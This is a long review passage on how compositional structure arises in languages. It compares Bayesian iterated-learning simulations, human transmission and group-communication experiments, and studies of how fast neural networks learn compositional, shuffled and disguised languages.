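In a simulation, researchers can state the learners' preference for simple languages as a formula, which they can't do with people or ordinary neural networks. Smith and colleagues used such a simulation in 2013 to test the trade-off between expressivity and learnability, and Kirby and colleagues combined simulations with an experiment on people in 2015. The simulated learners are called rational because they follow Bayes' rule. Each learner multiplies its prior weight for every language by the likelihood, which is the probability that a speaker of that language would have produced the messages heard so far. It then scales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior, and chooses a language from that.

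### The preference built into the simulated learners

The simulated world has four meanings, four messages and 256 languages, like the world of boxes and circles. Smith and colleagues gave languages with short descriptions the most weight. At the setting they used, which is the strongest their formula allows, a language's weight is proportional to

n<sub>1</sub>! × n<sub>2</sub>! × n<sub>3</sub>! × n<sub>4</sub>! × 2<sup>k</sup>.

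Here n<sub>1</sub> to n<sub>4</sub> are the numbers of meanings expressed by each of the four messages, so the factorials favour languages that use few messages. The exponent k is the number of attribute values (out of blue, red, box and circle) that always go with the same letter, counting only the first letter for colours and only the second for shapes.

A degenerate language uses one message for all four meanings and has four such regularities, so its weight is 4! × 2<sup>4</sup> = 384. A compositional language has the same four regularities but uses four messages, which gives 16. An unambiguous language with no regularities has a weight of 1. Adding up the weights of all 256 languages gives these shares:

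| Kind of language | Number of languages | Weight of each | Share of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | 4 | 384 | 27.3% |
| Partly degenerate | 228 | 4 to 64 | 70.8% |
| Compositional | 4 | 16 | 1.1% |
| Unambiguous, one regular letter | 8 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Holistic | 12 | 1 | 0.2% |

Compositional languages start with only 1.1% of the prior probability, but this is 59% of the probability assigned to the 24 unambiguous languages. If communication only ruled out ambiguity, compositional languages would therefore already have most of the remaining probability. Four of the twelve languages classed as holistic are compositional languages with the letters in the opposite order, which the formula doesn't count as regular.

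Each learner infers a mixture of languages rather than a single one, so that it can track changes in how its partner speaks. The settings make it expect one language to account for most of what it hears.

### The penalty for ambiguity

A simulated speaker has to convey one meaning out of a context of three. Suppose that its message for this meaning fits a of the three. The speaker then uses that message with a probability proportional to

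(1/a)<sup>γ</sup> × (1 − ε),

and each of the other three messages with a probability proportional to ε/3. The error rate ε is 0.05, and γ sets how strongly speakers avoid ambiguity. When γ is 0, speakers ignore the context and use their own message 95% of the time. When γ is 3, they still do so 95% of the time if the message fits only the intended meaning, but only 70% of the time if it fits two of the three meanings and 41% if it fits all three.

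A message in a degenerate language always fits all three. A speaker of "always say aa" therefore says aa 41% of the time and each of the other messages about 20% of the time. The next generation hears these messages with their meanings but without the contexts, so the language no longer looks degenerate.

### Which languages win

The simulated agents work in pairs. Both members first learn from the same 20 messages with their meanings. For the first pair, these come from a random holistic language. The two agents then talk for 40 rounds, taking turns as speaker. The listener updates its beliefs after every round, using at most the last 80 observations. Finally, 20 messages from one of the two become the training data for the next generation.

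To create pressure for learnability, Smith and colleagues replaced both agents with untrained ones in every generation. To remove most of that pressure, they let the same two agents continue and learn from their own output. They created pressure for expressivity by setting γ to 3. These were the outcomes, averaged over the last 50 of 100 generations:

| Pressure | New agents each generation | γ | Simulations | Dominant languages |
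|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability only | yes | 0 | 20 | degenerate |
| Expressivity only | no | 3 | 50 | the original holistic ones |
| Both | yes | 3 | 50 | compositional |

Under pressure for learnability alone, degenerate languages became more common than in the prior. Smith and colleagues had expected this because their learners assume that one language accounts for most of the data. Under pressure for expressivity alone, holistic languages survived because the two agents kept giving each other evidence for them. Under both pressures, languages that had 1.1% of the prior probability came to dominate.

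The coverage argument, that learners can work out unheard messages in a compositional language, explains little of this last outcome. In 20 random examples of four meanings, at least one meaning is missing only about 1% of the time, so learners almost always hear a holistic language in full. The compositional languages' advantage comes from the prior, which has a small effect compared with clear data. Between a holistic and a compositional language, the prior favours the compositional one by 16 to 1, but a single message that fits only the holistic one shifts the odds the other way by a factor of 57. The prior can therefore determine which language is learned only when errors have made the data unclear, though this can happen in any of the 100 generations.

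### Chains that reproduce their learners' biases

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed which languages a chain of Bayesian learners comes to speak when there is no pressure to communicate. The result depends on how each learner chooses a language from its posterior. If learners sample, so that they choose a language with 60% of the posterior probability 60% of the time, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges along the chain to that language's prior probability.

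The core of the proof is short. Suppose that the teacher speaks language h with the prior probability P(h). Let P(d) be the overall probability that the teacher produces the data d. A learner who hears d chooses h with probability P(h|d), and by Bayes' rule

P(h|d) × P(d) = P(d|h) × P(h).

Adding up the right-hand side over all possible data gives P(h), because the probabilities P(d|h) add up to 1. The learner therefore also speaks h with probability P(h), and so does every later learner. By a standard theorem, the chain approaches this distribution from any starting point, as long as it can move from any language to any other, for instance through speakers' errors.

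In one of their examples, two languages agree on half of all objects. Each learner hears one example, 5% of examples contain an error, and the first language has a prior probability of 0.6. If the chain starts with a speaker of the second language, the formulas give the next four learners chances of 36%, 50%, 56% and 58% of choosing the first language, so the starting language soon has little effect.

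Other learners always pick the most probable language, and a chain of them can turn a weak bias into a strong tendency. In the same case, such a chain speaks the first language 95% of the time in the long run, for any prior probability of that language between 0.5 and 0.95. This is because even a slight preference for the first language decides the choice when the example a learner receives fits both languages, while even a fairly strong preference is not enough when the example fits only the second.

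Griffiths and Kalish also simulated a world of four meanings and four messages, with 4 compositional languages and 256 arbitrary ones. When learners sampled a language, compositional languages appeared about as often as the prior predicted, however many examples each learner heard; more examples only slowed the changes. When learners instead picked the most probable language, the number of examples mattered. With half the prior on compositional languages and an error rate of 5%, these chains contained only compositional languages if each learner heard one or two examples, but arbitrary languages also appeared if each heard three or more. With only 1% of the prior on compositional languages, learners never chose one.

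*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) discusses the objection that simulated learners produce compositional languages only because their designers built in a preference for them. Kirby replies that the amount of data and the structure of the meanings also affect the results, and that very different learners, from neural networks to programs that infer grammars, arrived at similar languages. But he grants that what is built into the learners is often unclear. For learners who sample a language from their posterior, the objection is correct about the final outcome, since the distribution of languages in the chain converges to the learners' prior.

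Smith and colleagues' simulated learners also sample, yet under both pressures they end up far from the prior. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that learners know how speakers choose their messages. New agents that receive messages without contexts don't know this. Communication moved the simulated population away from ambiguous languages, but among the remaining languages, those with the highest prior weight prevailed. With a prior that favoured holistic languages, the same procedure would presumably have produced holistic ones.

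Griffiths and Kalish use the prior to cover everything that affects how readily a learner adopts a language, including limited memory and experience from other areas, so it needn't be innate or specific to language. They also mention that training a neural network by gradient descent can be interpreted as choosing the most probable hypothesis. If so, a chain of networks could strengthen a slight bias either for or against compositional languages.

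### Chains of people

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) replaced the simulated learners with people. The meanings were 27 moving objects, one for each combination of three colours, three shapes and three kinds of movement. The first participant in each chain studied random invented words for 14 of the objects and then named all 27. The next participant studied some of these answers, again for about half the objects, and so on down the chain. Each of the two experiments had four chains of ten people.

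The test included 13 objects that were new to each participant. Only about one in 700 random selections of 14 objects lacks one of the colours, shapes or movements, so a learner of a compositional language would nearly always have encountered all the parts needed to name the other 13.

In the first experiment, the languages became easier to learn because they lost words. In the most extreme case, one word came to stand for every object but one. Another chain arrived at five words: one for everything that moved sideways, one for everything that spiralled, and three for bouncing objects of different shapes. A newcomer could reproduce this language accurately after seeing half the objects, but it had no separate words for red and blue squares. The participants only had to reproduce words, so they had no reason to preserve such distinctions.

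In the second experiment, the researchers removed duplicates before passing a language on. If a participant had used one word for several objects, only one of those objects could appear with that word in the next person's training data. The languages again became easier to learn, but this time through recurring parts within words. In one language, words began with n for black objects, l for blue and r for red, and their endings indicated the movement. The middle part, for shape, was less regular.

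This matches the simulation's prediction, although the experimenters' filter was only a substitute for communication. *Induction and interaction in the evolution of language and conceptual structure* (Carr, 2019) compared such a filter with real communication, using triangles that varied continuously instead of falling into ready-made categories. With learning alone, people grouped similar triangles under a shrinking number of words. Loose, statistical compositional structure appeared only when participants communicated, and not when an artificial rule kept the language expressive. The filter's effect in the 2008 experiment may therefore have depended on the neat grid of colours, shapes and movements.

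### New learners or the same partner

The two experiments from 2008 varied the pressure for expressivity but had new learners in every generation. Testing whether new learners are necessary also requires studying people who keep the same partner. Smith and colleagues cite two drawing experiments that allow a rough comparison. Garrod, Fay and colleagues (2007) asked pairs to draw the same concepts for each other repeatedly, and the pairs developed a separate symbol for each concept. Theisen-White, Kirby and Oberlander (2011) had each new pair first watch the previous pair's drawings, and used groups of related concepts, such as teacher, school and teaching. Over the generations, the drawings developed one part for the field and another for the person, building or activity.

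Kirby and colleagues made this comparison in a single experiment in 2015. Pairs of people learned invented words for a small set of pictures and used them to communicate. In one condition, the pairs formed chains, with each new pair learning the words the last pair had used. In the other, the closed groups, the same two people continued for several rounds. People in both conditions had to make themselves understood, but newcomers had to learn the words only in the chains.

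The chains developed languages with reusable parts, and the closed pairs ended up with an unrelated word for each picture. Tamariz and Kirby (2016), in *The cultural evolution of language*, print one of the chains' final languages, which is nearly compositional. Eleven of its twelve words consist of a stem (ege, mega or gamene, once spelled gamane) followed by wawa, wawu, wuwu or nothing. The twelfth, wulagi, is irregular and presumably replaces mega-wawu.

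Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, report that later experiments repeated the finding with other meanings and with artificial sign languages, but they doubt the explanation. People in the closed pairs had only one partner and a small, fixed set of pictures, so they had time to memorise a separate word for each picture. In their view, the experiment shows what happens when communication demands little of memory, and ordinary communication demands more.

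Pairs don't always settle on holistic languages. In a 2007 study by Selten and Warglien, cited by Raviv and colleagues, people described shapes and patterns with strings of consonants, and 12 per cent of the pairs developed compositional codes without any new learners.

### Structure in a single generation

Raviv and colleagues tested six groups of four people. Members changed partners every round, and no newcomers joined. Each scene showed one of four unfamiliar shapes moving in some direction and had its own fill pattern. Each group began by inventing words for eight scenes. One partner then typed a description, and the other had to pick the scene from eight candidates. In most rounds the experimenters added three scenes, until there were 23.

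The languages nevertheless became steadily more structured. Raviv and colleagues measured this with a form of topographic similarity, which reached about 0.6 in some groups. In one language, hakima-hi-mwahp described a certain shape moving up and to the right. Hi meant up, mwahp meant right, na meant down and hinn meant left. Hakima had started as the name of a single scene, and the group extended it to all scenes with that shape.

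Names for new scenes also changed less once the languages had more structure. Raviv and colleagues compared the names for each scene from one round to the next, on a scale where 1 means no change. The average was 0.35 for scenes introduced in the second round and 0.49 for those introduced in the sixth. People apparently needed less negotiation to name a new scene when they could build the name from existing parts. Group members never fully agreed, though, and even in the last round two members' names for the same scene shared only about half their letters on average.

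The experiment combined two possible sources of pressure: several partners and a growing set of meanings. To separate them, Raviv and colleagues analysed these six groups together with 18 others, for a total of 144 people in groups of four or eight. The structure score was about 0.04 higher for each additional partner. The number of scenes predicted structure when the round was the only other factor in the analysis, but had practically no effect (0.0001 per scene) once the analysis included the number of partners.

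Raviv and colleagues therefore attribute the compositional structure to the number of partners. If a language has no system, people have to agree on every word with each partner and remember everyone's variants in the meantime. The evidence is a statistical comparison, because the numbers of partners and scenes both rose during the early rounds and no group had a fixed set of scenes from the start. An experiment that varied the two independently would be more convincing.

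These results are compatible with a trade-off between expressivity and simplicity, and Raviv and colleagues accept that both pressures are necessary. But the results contradict the stronger claim that only new generations can create the pressure for simplicity. Someone who meets a new partner also has to learn unfamiliar words from limited experience, even if neither of them is a beginner.

### Simplicity without new learners

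Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, derive language-like structure without simulating generations of learners. They start from the premise that people produce and understand language one piece at a time and can keep only a limited amount in mind. They measure this load by predictive information, the amount that the earlier part of a sequence reveals about the later part. In their simulations, codes with low predictive information expressed roughly independent features of a meaning in separate, compact pieces, much like words and phrases. They also found that real languages have lower predictive information than comparable artificial baselines.

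Suppose, for example, that three quarters of all objects are blue and, independently, three quarters are boxes. In a compositional language, the first letter depends only on colour and the second only on shape, so the first letter gives no information about the second. In a holistic language with ab for the blue box, aa for the red box, ba for the blue circle and bb for the red circle, the first letter gives about 0.14 bits of information about the second. The compositional language's advantage depends on which objects people talk about and how often. If all four are equally common, the first letter gives no information about the second in either language.

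This theory still requires a language to be expressive, but it replaces the needs of newcomers with the limits of everyone who uses the language. It could explain why structure appeared in closed groups. It explains which codes are efficient, but not how a population comes to adopt one. It also requires limited memory, which neural networks may not have in the relevant sense.

Memory limits can also create structure in chains where nobody communicates. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) asked people to recall meaningless sequences, and each person's answers became the next person's material. The sets of sequences developed statistical properties like those of language, which Cornish and colleagues attribute to people remembering sequences in chunks. Tamariz and Kirby describe a similar experiment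 by Verhoef, in which people reproduced twelve slide-whistle sounds. After ten generations, many of the sounds were made of shared elements. Learning alone can therefore produce reusable parts, but the parts in these experiments didn't stand for anything, so the results don't establish whether a language will link its parts to parts of meanings.

Imel and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, question the view that learning makes languages simple while communication makes them expressive. Lossy compression means shortening a description at the cost of some detail, as when people call many shades "blue". The complexity of a naming system limits how accurately it can convey meanings. Imel and colleagues analysed chains of people who learned names for colours and for circles, and found that the naming systems moved towards this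 limit. Learning therefore seemed to favour systems that were accurate for their level of complexity, rather than just simple.

Carr, by contrast, concluded from his own experiments that learners prefer simplicity and that chains amplify this preference until few distinctions remain. The two findings can be reconciled. The limit on efficiency is a curve showing the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. A language with a single word for everything lies at the lower end of this curve, because no language that simple could be more accurate. The language in a chain can therefore become more efficient while losing distinctions. Efficiency in this sense concerns which meanings share a word, so it doesn't by itself predict that words will have reusable parts.

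### Learners whose biases nobody knows

The simulation shows that both pressures together can produce compositional languages when learners find those languages simpler than holistic ones, but it can't show which learners do. Researchers also can't always infer a learner's bias from the result of a chain. In the two-language example, learners who pick the most probable language produce the same long-run result whether the prior is 0.51 or 0.94. A failure to develop structure doesn't prove that learners lack a preference for compositional languages, because the simulated pairs under expressivity pressure alone had that preference and still kept their holistic languages.

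Experiments with people have a different problem, because the participants already speak a language. Raviv and colleagues tested adult native speakers of Dutch, who had used stems and endings all their lives. Their tendency to build words from parts could come from limited memory, this experience or both, and the experiments can't show which. Testing children doesn't settle the matter. Raviv and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment by Raviv and Arnon in which children created simple systematic languages but not compositional ones. Raviv and Arnon attribute this to children being worse at learning the languages, rather than to a different preference.

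These studies provide the least evidence about listeners. The 2008 experiments measured learnability by whether people could reproduce a language's words, which is a speaker's task, and no participant had to work out what a word meant. In the later experiments, every participant both spoke and listened, and the simulated agents used one set of beliefs for both roles. These populations could therefore have developed compositional languages even if such languages were easier only for speakers.

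## Teaching ready-made languages to untrained networks

Researchers can separate learning a language from inventing one by writing the language themselves. They pair each meaning with a message and train a new network on the pairs. Then they train another new network, with the same design and settings, on a different language. If the first network improves faster, its language is faster to learn. This comparison is hard to make for languages that networks invent, because those languages change during training along with the networks.

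A network learning to speak is trained to reproduce the message that the list gives for each object. When the network is learning to listen, a program looks up an object's message in the list instead of a speaker producing the message, and the network has to identify the object from that message.

Experimenters usually create the holistic language by randomly reassigning the messages of a compositional language to the objects. Both languages then have one distinct message per object, so they are equally expressive, and only the way messages are matched to meanings can explain a difference in learning.

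### Perfect and shuffled languages

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, ran this test on listeners in a referential game. The game had 32 objects (eight colours and four shapes), and each message was two letters from an eight-letter alphabet. The listener had to pick the right object from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Li and Bowling wrote one perfectly compositional language and shuffled it in 100 ways, producing languages with an average topographic similarity of 0.13. They then taught the languages to 30 new listeners for 1,000 training steps.

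The listeners learned the perfect language much faster. At 100 rounds per step, the batch size Li and Bowling used in training, a listener played 100,000 rounds, or more than 3,000 for each object. It therefore saw every message many times, so the result is about learning speed, not sample complexity. Li and Bowling built on this result in experiments where they repeatedly replaced the listener during training.

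In 2020, Ren and colleagues tested speakers and listeners separately, using languages for 64 objects. They compared a language with a topographic similarity of 1, a shuffled one with 0.21, and several in between that had developed in their other experiments. Both speakers and listeners learned the more structured languages faster.

Speakers learning a language with little structure also produced messages that were, for a time, more structured than the ones they were learning from, and only later came to match them. A speaker whose training stops early can therefore pass on a more regular language than it received. A listener produces no messages, so any influence it has on the language must come through the game.

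In Ren and colleagues' explanation of the listener's advantage, the listener gives every pair of message and object a score, and raising one pair's score also raises the scores of similar pairs. Suppose the listener trains on ab for the blue circle in the four-object world. In the compositional language, two other correct pairs differ from this one by one letter and one attribute: aa for the blue box and bb for the red circle. In the holistic language, only bb for the red circle is this close. One training step therefore helps with two other messages in the compositional language and with one in the holistic language. But it also raises the scores of wrong pairs, such as ab for the blue box, which are even closer to the trained pair. The argument makes a listener's advantage plausible but doesn't prove it.

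In these lists each object always has the same message, while a newcomer to a population may hear several for the same object. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila et al., 2026) shows that languages are easier to learn when members of a population agree more on which symbol to use. The messages in that study are single symbols, so this advantage can't come from reusable parts. Compositionality is therefore one of several things that can make a language easy to learn.

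### Bags of objects

Guo and colleagues found in 2019 that the listener's advantage can disappear when the same meanings reach the networks in a different form. Each meaning was a bag of zero to five objects of type A and zero to five of type B, which makes 36 bags, or 35 without the empty one. Messages had up to two characters from an alphabet of ten. The listener had to pick the speaker's bag from 15 candidates.

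The bags came in three formats. A bag with two As and three Bs could be two rows of zeros and ones, 001000 and 000100, in which the position of the 1, counting from zero, gives the number. It could also be an image of the objects, or an unordered set of five items, each marked A or B. Only the rows give the numbers directly. With a set, the network has to count. The format matters for listeners as well as speakers, because the candidates listeners choose from are in the same format.

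Guo and colleagues taught three languages, one compositional, one holistic and one emergent, to new speakers and new listeners, ten times each with different starting weights. They designed the compositional language by hand and shuffled its messages to make the holistic one. They took the emergent language from a pair of networks that had learned to play the game perfectly, and expected it to be largely holistic. In a separate experiment, they ran a chain of generations for each format of the game to see whether a compositional language would develop.

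| Format of the bags | Fastest for speakers | Fastest for listeners | Structure increased in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of zeros and ones | compositional | compositional | yes |
| Images | compositional and emergent about equal | compositional | yes |
| Unordered sets | compositional | emergent | no |

With sets, speakers still learned the compositional language fastest, but the chain did not develop one. Guo and colleagues conclude that a chain favours compositional languages only if listeners learn them in fewer training steps than other languages. They leave speakers out of this condition partly because of the claimed proof discussed above.

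The chains' design suggests how listeners could have this influence. A new speaker first learned to reproduce the previous speaker's messages. It then played the game with a listener that had never encountered the language, and both networks could adjust. If the listener struggled with a message, the speaker could drift towards a different one.

The evidence for this conclusion is thin because it comes from three conditions with one chain each, although Guo and colleagues report that the results varied little in earlier exploratory runs. Each format also required its own type of network to read it, so the format and the architecture changed together.

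The chains also lacked the usual transmission bottleneck, since each speaker learned from 2,000 sampled messages. Guo and colleagues instead limited training time, giving each speaker just enough steps to learn a predefined compositional language completely. A language that took longer to learn would reach the next generation with errors, so the chains tested selection for learning speed.

### Why unordered sets might be different

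Guo and colleagues did not know why listeners learned the emergent language faster from sets. *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (Guo, 2019), a master's thesis on the same problem, contains a clue. It measures the topographic similarity of several languages in two ways. The first counts how many of the two numbers differ between bags, so two As are as far from three As as from five. The second uses the size of the difference, so two As are closer to three than to five.

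| Language | Counting differing numbers | Using the size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Emergent, reconstruction game | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Emergent, referential game | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Holistic | −0.04 | 0.01 |

The emergent languages had little structure by the usual measure, but more than the compositional language by the other measure. In one emergent language, the messages for bags with five Bs and zero to five As were tthh, thhh, thww, hhwh, hwww and wwww. The messages change gradually as the number of As increases, though no letter stands for a number. The compositional language uses an unrelated symbol for each number, like the digits 2 and 3.

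The emergent languages may therefore have suited the listeners because they followed the similarities in the input. A set with three As and a set with four As share most of their items. Rows of zeros and ones lack this gradation, because moving the 1 by one position changes the row as much as moving it by four.

Another of Guo's experiments supports this explanation. Guo replaced the sets in the referential game with rows that gave the numbers directly. Both speakers and listeners then learned a language faster the more compositional it was by the usual measure. A chain with these inputs also developed a nearly compositional language for up to eight objects of each type, with a few repeated messages, such as sv for three As with either five or six Bs. A chain with sets had raised the measure based on the size of differences by about 0.1 but produced nothing resembling numerals.

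Guo hypothesizes that compositional languages need inputs with a separate part for each attribute. The images are hard to reconcile with this hypothesis, because no particular group of pixels gives the number of As, yet listeners learned the compositional language fastest from images. The network that processed the images may have extracted the numbers itself, but Guo left this open.

The exception for sets also depended on the game. In the reconstruction game, the listener had to list the objects one by one, and it clearly learned emergent languages faster than the compositional one. In the referential game, accuracy was very similar for the emergent languages and the two-letter compositional one, although the listener's loss (the quantity that training minimises) was lower for the emergent languages.

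Guo also trained listeners on 80% of the possible bags, with four types of objects, and tested them on unseen bags. The listeners understood unseen messages in the emergent languages, and improved faster on these than on unseen messages in the compositional language. However, the emergent messages had eight letters and the compositional ones had four, which makes the comparison uneven because extra letters can make a message easier to interpret.

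### A language that mixes its attributes

Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, wrote a language that looks irregular but follows a short rule, a kind that shuffling almost never produces. Their objects have two attributes with 31 values each. In the compositional language, the message repeats the two values. In the other, which they call entangled, the first symbol is the first value minus the second, and the second symbol is the sum of the two values. If a result falls outside the range, they add or subtract 31.

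The object (5, 3) thus has the message (2, 8), because 5 − 3 = 2 and 5 + 3 = 8. The object (5, 4) has the message (1, 9), so changing one attribute changes both symbols. A listener that receives only the first symbol, 2, can rule out most objects but no value of either attribute, because each value of the first attribute still pairs with a different value of the second. Both symbols together determine the object, because half of 2 + 8 is 5 and half of 8 − 2 is 3. (If the number to be halved is odd, adding 31 first makes it even.) The entangled language uses the same 961 messages as the compositional one, and both are unambiguous.

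Kharitonov and Baroni gave listeners three tasks. In the identity task, the listener had to output the original two values. In the entangled task, it had to output their difference and sum, calculated as in the entangled language. In the linear task, it had to output two other combinations, so that neither language gave the answers directly. The listeners were LSTMs and GRUs, two common types of network that read a message symbol by symbol. Kharitonov and Baroni ran each setting 20 times and held back a fifth of the objects for testing. The table gives the number of epochs (passes through the training data) until the listener got every training message right, followed by its accuracy on unseen objects.

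| Listener and language | Identity task | Linear task | Entangled task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, compositional | 5.3 epochs, 97% | 30.0 epochs, 0% | 20.1 epochs, 6% |
| LSTM, entangled | 20.1 epochs, 8% | 26.6 epochs, 0% | 5.5 epochs, 97% |
| GRU, compositional | 5.6 epochs, 97% | 94.0 epochs, 0% | 57.4 epochs, 6% |
| GRU, entangled | 37.2 epochs, 10% | 91.5 epochs, 0% | 5.7 epochs, 97% |

In the identity task, which is the ordinary reconstruction game, listeners learned the compositional language much faster than the other language and were much more accurate with it on unseen objects. In the entangled task, the other language had an equally clear advantage. In the linear task, listeners learned both languages about equally slowly and failed on unseen objects with either. Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that a compositional language has no special benefits independent of the task, and suggest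 that researchers might aim directly for properties such as fast learning and generalization.

In the identity task, an LSTM listener took about 20 epochs to correctly decode every training message of the entangled language, but it correctly decoded only 8% of the messages for new objects. It had evidently memorised most of the roughly 770 training messages without discovering the language's one-line rule.

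The reversal weakens the general claim less if "meaning" refers to what the listener must output. In the entangled task, each symbol of the entangled language gives exactly one output, while the compositional language mixes the outputs. The entangled language is therefore the compositional one relative to this task, and the near-symmetry of the table is expected. Kharitonov and Baroni define compositionality by the parts of the speaker's input, but they note that the entangled symbols match the outputs.

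This reply preserves the claim for games in which the listener must return the attributes that the speaker saw, since the two definitions then agree. But it also makes compositionality depend on what listeners do with a language, so the same language can be compositional for one listener and not for another who needs different information from the same messages.

The reply also does not cover their other experiment, in which listeners had to recover the position of a point inside a circle. One language gave the point's two coordinates, each rounded to one of 100 steps. The other gave the coordinates after rotating the plane by 45 degrees, so that the point (0.6, 0.2) becomes about (0.28, 0.57). Each symbol of the rotated language depends equally on both original coordinates, so the language is not compositional relative to either the input or the output. Yet in ten runs per language, LSTM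 listeners learned both about equally fast and were about equally accurate on new points.

Rotating by 45 degrees means taking the difference and the sum of the coordinates and dividing both by the square root of 2. The entangled language uses the same mixture, so mixing alone can't be what slowed the listeners down there. The two tasks differ in their outputs. A position consists of two continuous quantities, and a network's last layer, which adds up weighted inputs, can undo a rotation as easily as it can leave the coordinates alone. In the identity task, the listener had to choose among 31 separate categories for each attribute, and the sums and differences wrapped around at 31, which a final layer of weighted sums can't undo.

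### Rules that people miss

If networks can use mixtures that look irregular to people, measures of compositionality based on human intuition may overlook structure that matters to a network. Perkins (2021), in *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not*, tested this with a larger family of languages. Each started with a compositional language in which every attribute value had its own short word and the words followed one another in a fixed order. Perkins then disguised the language in one of four ways:

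- A fixed reordering moved the letters of every message to new positions, always in the same way.
- A variable word order kept the words whole, but the value of one attribute determined their order.
- A random projection turned the message into numbers, multiplied them by a fixed random matrix and converted the result back into letters.
- A running sum replaced each letter, treated as a number, by the total of all letters so far. With the four letters 0 to 3, the message 1302 becomes 1002, because totals start again from 0 after 3.

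Networks learned to produce 20-letter messages in these languages for objects with five attributes of ten values each. Perkins counted the training steps a network needed to get 80% of the letters right, expressed this as a multiple of the steps needed for the undisguised language, and stopped training at 20 times that number. People recruited online had a smaller task with only shape and colour, and the words were three-letter English abbreviations such as "red" and "cir". They had to write the codes for three combinations they had not been able to study.

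| Language | People, accuracy on unseen combinations | LSTM speaker, relative steps | Feedforward speaker, relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | high | 1 | 1 |
| Variable word order | 70% | 1.6 | 7 |
| Fixed reordering | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Random projection | 4% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Running sum | 2% | 7 | over 20 |
| Holistic | not tested | over 20 | over 20 |

A fixed reordering made no difference to these networks but confused most people. The fixed reordering was far easier than a variable word order for the feedforward network, which produces all the letters at once, while people found the variable word order easier. Topographic similarity and the other measures Perkins tried were low for every disguise except the fixed reordering. They therefore did not distinguish the random projection, which networks learned fairly quickly, from a holistic language.

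The LSTM speaker did learn the running sum, but it needed seven times as many steps as for the undisguised language, and the feedforward network did not learn it within the limit. The comparison with people also has a weakness, because "redcir" and "cirred" contain recognisable English and a scrambled version doesn't. When Perkins used invented words, people did poorly on the unseen combinations in all the languages. The results may therefore reflect how well each disguise hid familiar words as much as any difference in how people and networks combine parts.

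Perkins also included a learner that stored every pair in a table. It learned all the languages at almost the same rate, with a ratio of 1.06 for the holistic one. Like Freeborn's simplest listeners, it can't benefit when a language builds its signals from parts. The large advantage that structured languages have with the networks therefore comes from how the networks learn, not from the lists themselves.

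The spare capacity that Galke, Ram and Raviv pointed to did not remove the advantage in learning speed, at least in these speakers. An LSTM speaker with about 13 million weights instead of 140,000 still needed more than 20 times as many steps for the holistic language as for the undisguised one.

Perkins suggests that hidden regularities of this kind could explain why networks that develop apparently unstructured languages can still handle new meanings. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) instead proposes that these languages are compositional but contain variation that keeps the usual measures from detecting their structure.

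### What the listener has to compute

Perkins trained listeners on the same languages but tested them differently. Each listener trained for as many steps as it needed to reach 95% accuracy on the undisguised language. The table gives its accuracy on the training data for each of the other languages after the same number of steps, averaged over three runs. Guessing gives about 10%.

| Listener | Fixed reordering | Variable word order | Running sum | Random projection | Holistic |
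|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 100% | 84% | 44% | 77% | 10% |
| Convolutional | 97% | 82% | 92% | 57% | 11% |
| LSTM, one layer | 93% | 88% | 83% | 53% | 9% |
| GRU, two layers | 93% | 97% | 94% | 57% | 11% |

Listeners of every architecture had learned almost nothing of the holistic language by the time they had nearly mastered the compositional one. For the disguised languages, the architecture mattered a lot. Undoing a running sum only takes subtracting each letter from the next. This suits a network that reads the letters in order, and also a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to neighbouring letters all along the message. The feedforward listener has separate weights for every position, so it has to learn the subtraction separately for each one.

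Results for speakers don't carry over to listeners. With two-layer networks of the same recurrent type (SRU, a faster relative of the LSTM), speakers reached 79% on the random projection and 72% on the running sum, while listeners reached 55% on the random projection and 89% on the running sum. Speakers have a higher chance accuracy, since guessing one of four letters is right 25% of the time, but this can't explain why speakers did better on the random projection and listeners on the running sum. A running sum requires the speaker to keep track of everything it has produced so far, while the listener only needs to compare neighbouring letters.

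Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, provide a replication with GRU listeners in the reconstruction game. Their alphabet was too small to give each attribute value its own letter, so each value was represented by a short word, as in Perkins's languages. They counted the epochs a listener needed to exceed 99% accuracy and averaged the counts over eight runs.

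| How the language forms its messages | Epochs |
|---|---|
| Words one after another | 4.9 |
| Letters of different words interleaved | 4.9 |
| Words of different lengths | 10.0 |
| One attribute reorders the letters of another's word | 20.3 |
| Words partly overlap, and overlapping letters are added | 24.9 |
| Words stand for combinations of values | 29.1 |
| Words overlap completely, and all letters are added | over 100 |
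| Random messages | over 100 |

Ordinary compositional languages again had a large advantage over random ones. Interleaving the words made no difference to the listeners. This agrees with Perkins's result for fixed reordering, and Gilberti and colleagues contrast it with findings on human learners.

The language with completely overlapping words matters most for the theory. Each value has its own word, and a fixed rule combines the words by adding their letters, starting again from zero when a total exceeds the alphabet. This gives the language a much shorter description than a random one, but the listeners failed to learn either within 100 epochs. If a shorter description were enough to make a language easier for networks to learn, this one should have been easier than the random one.

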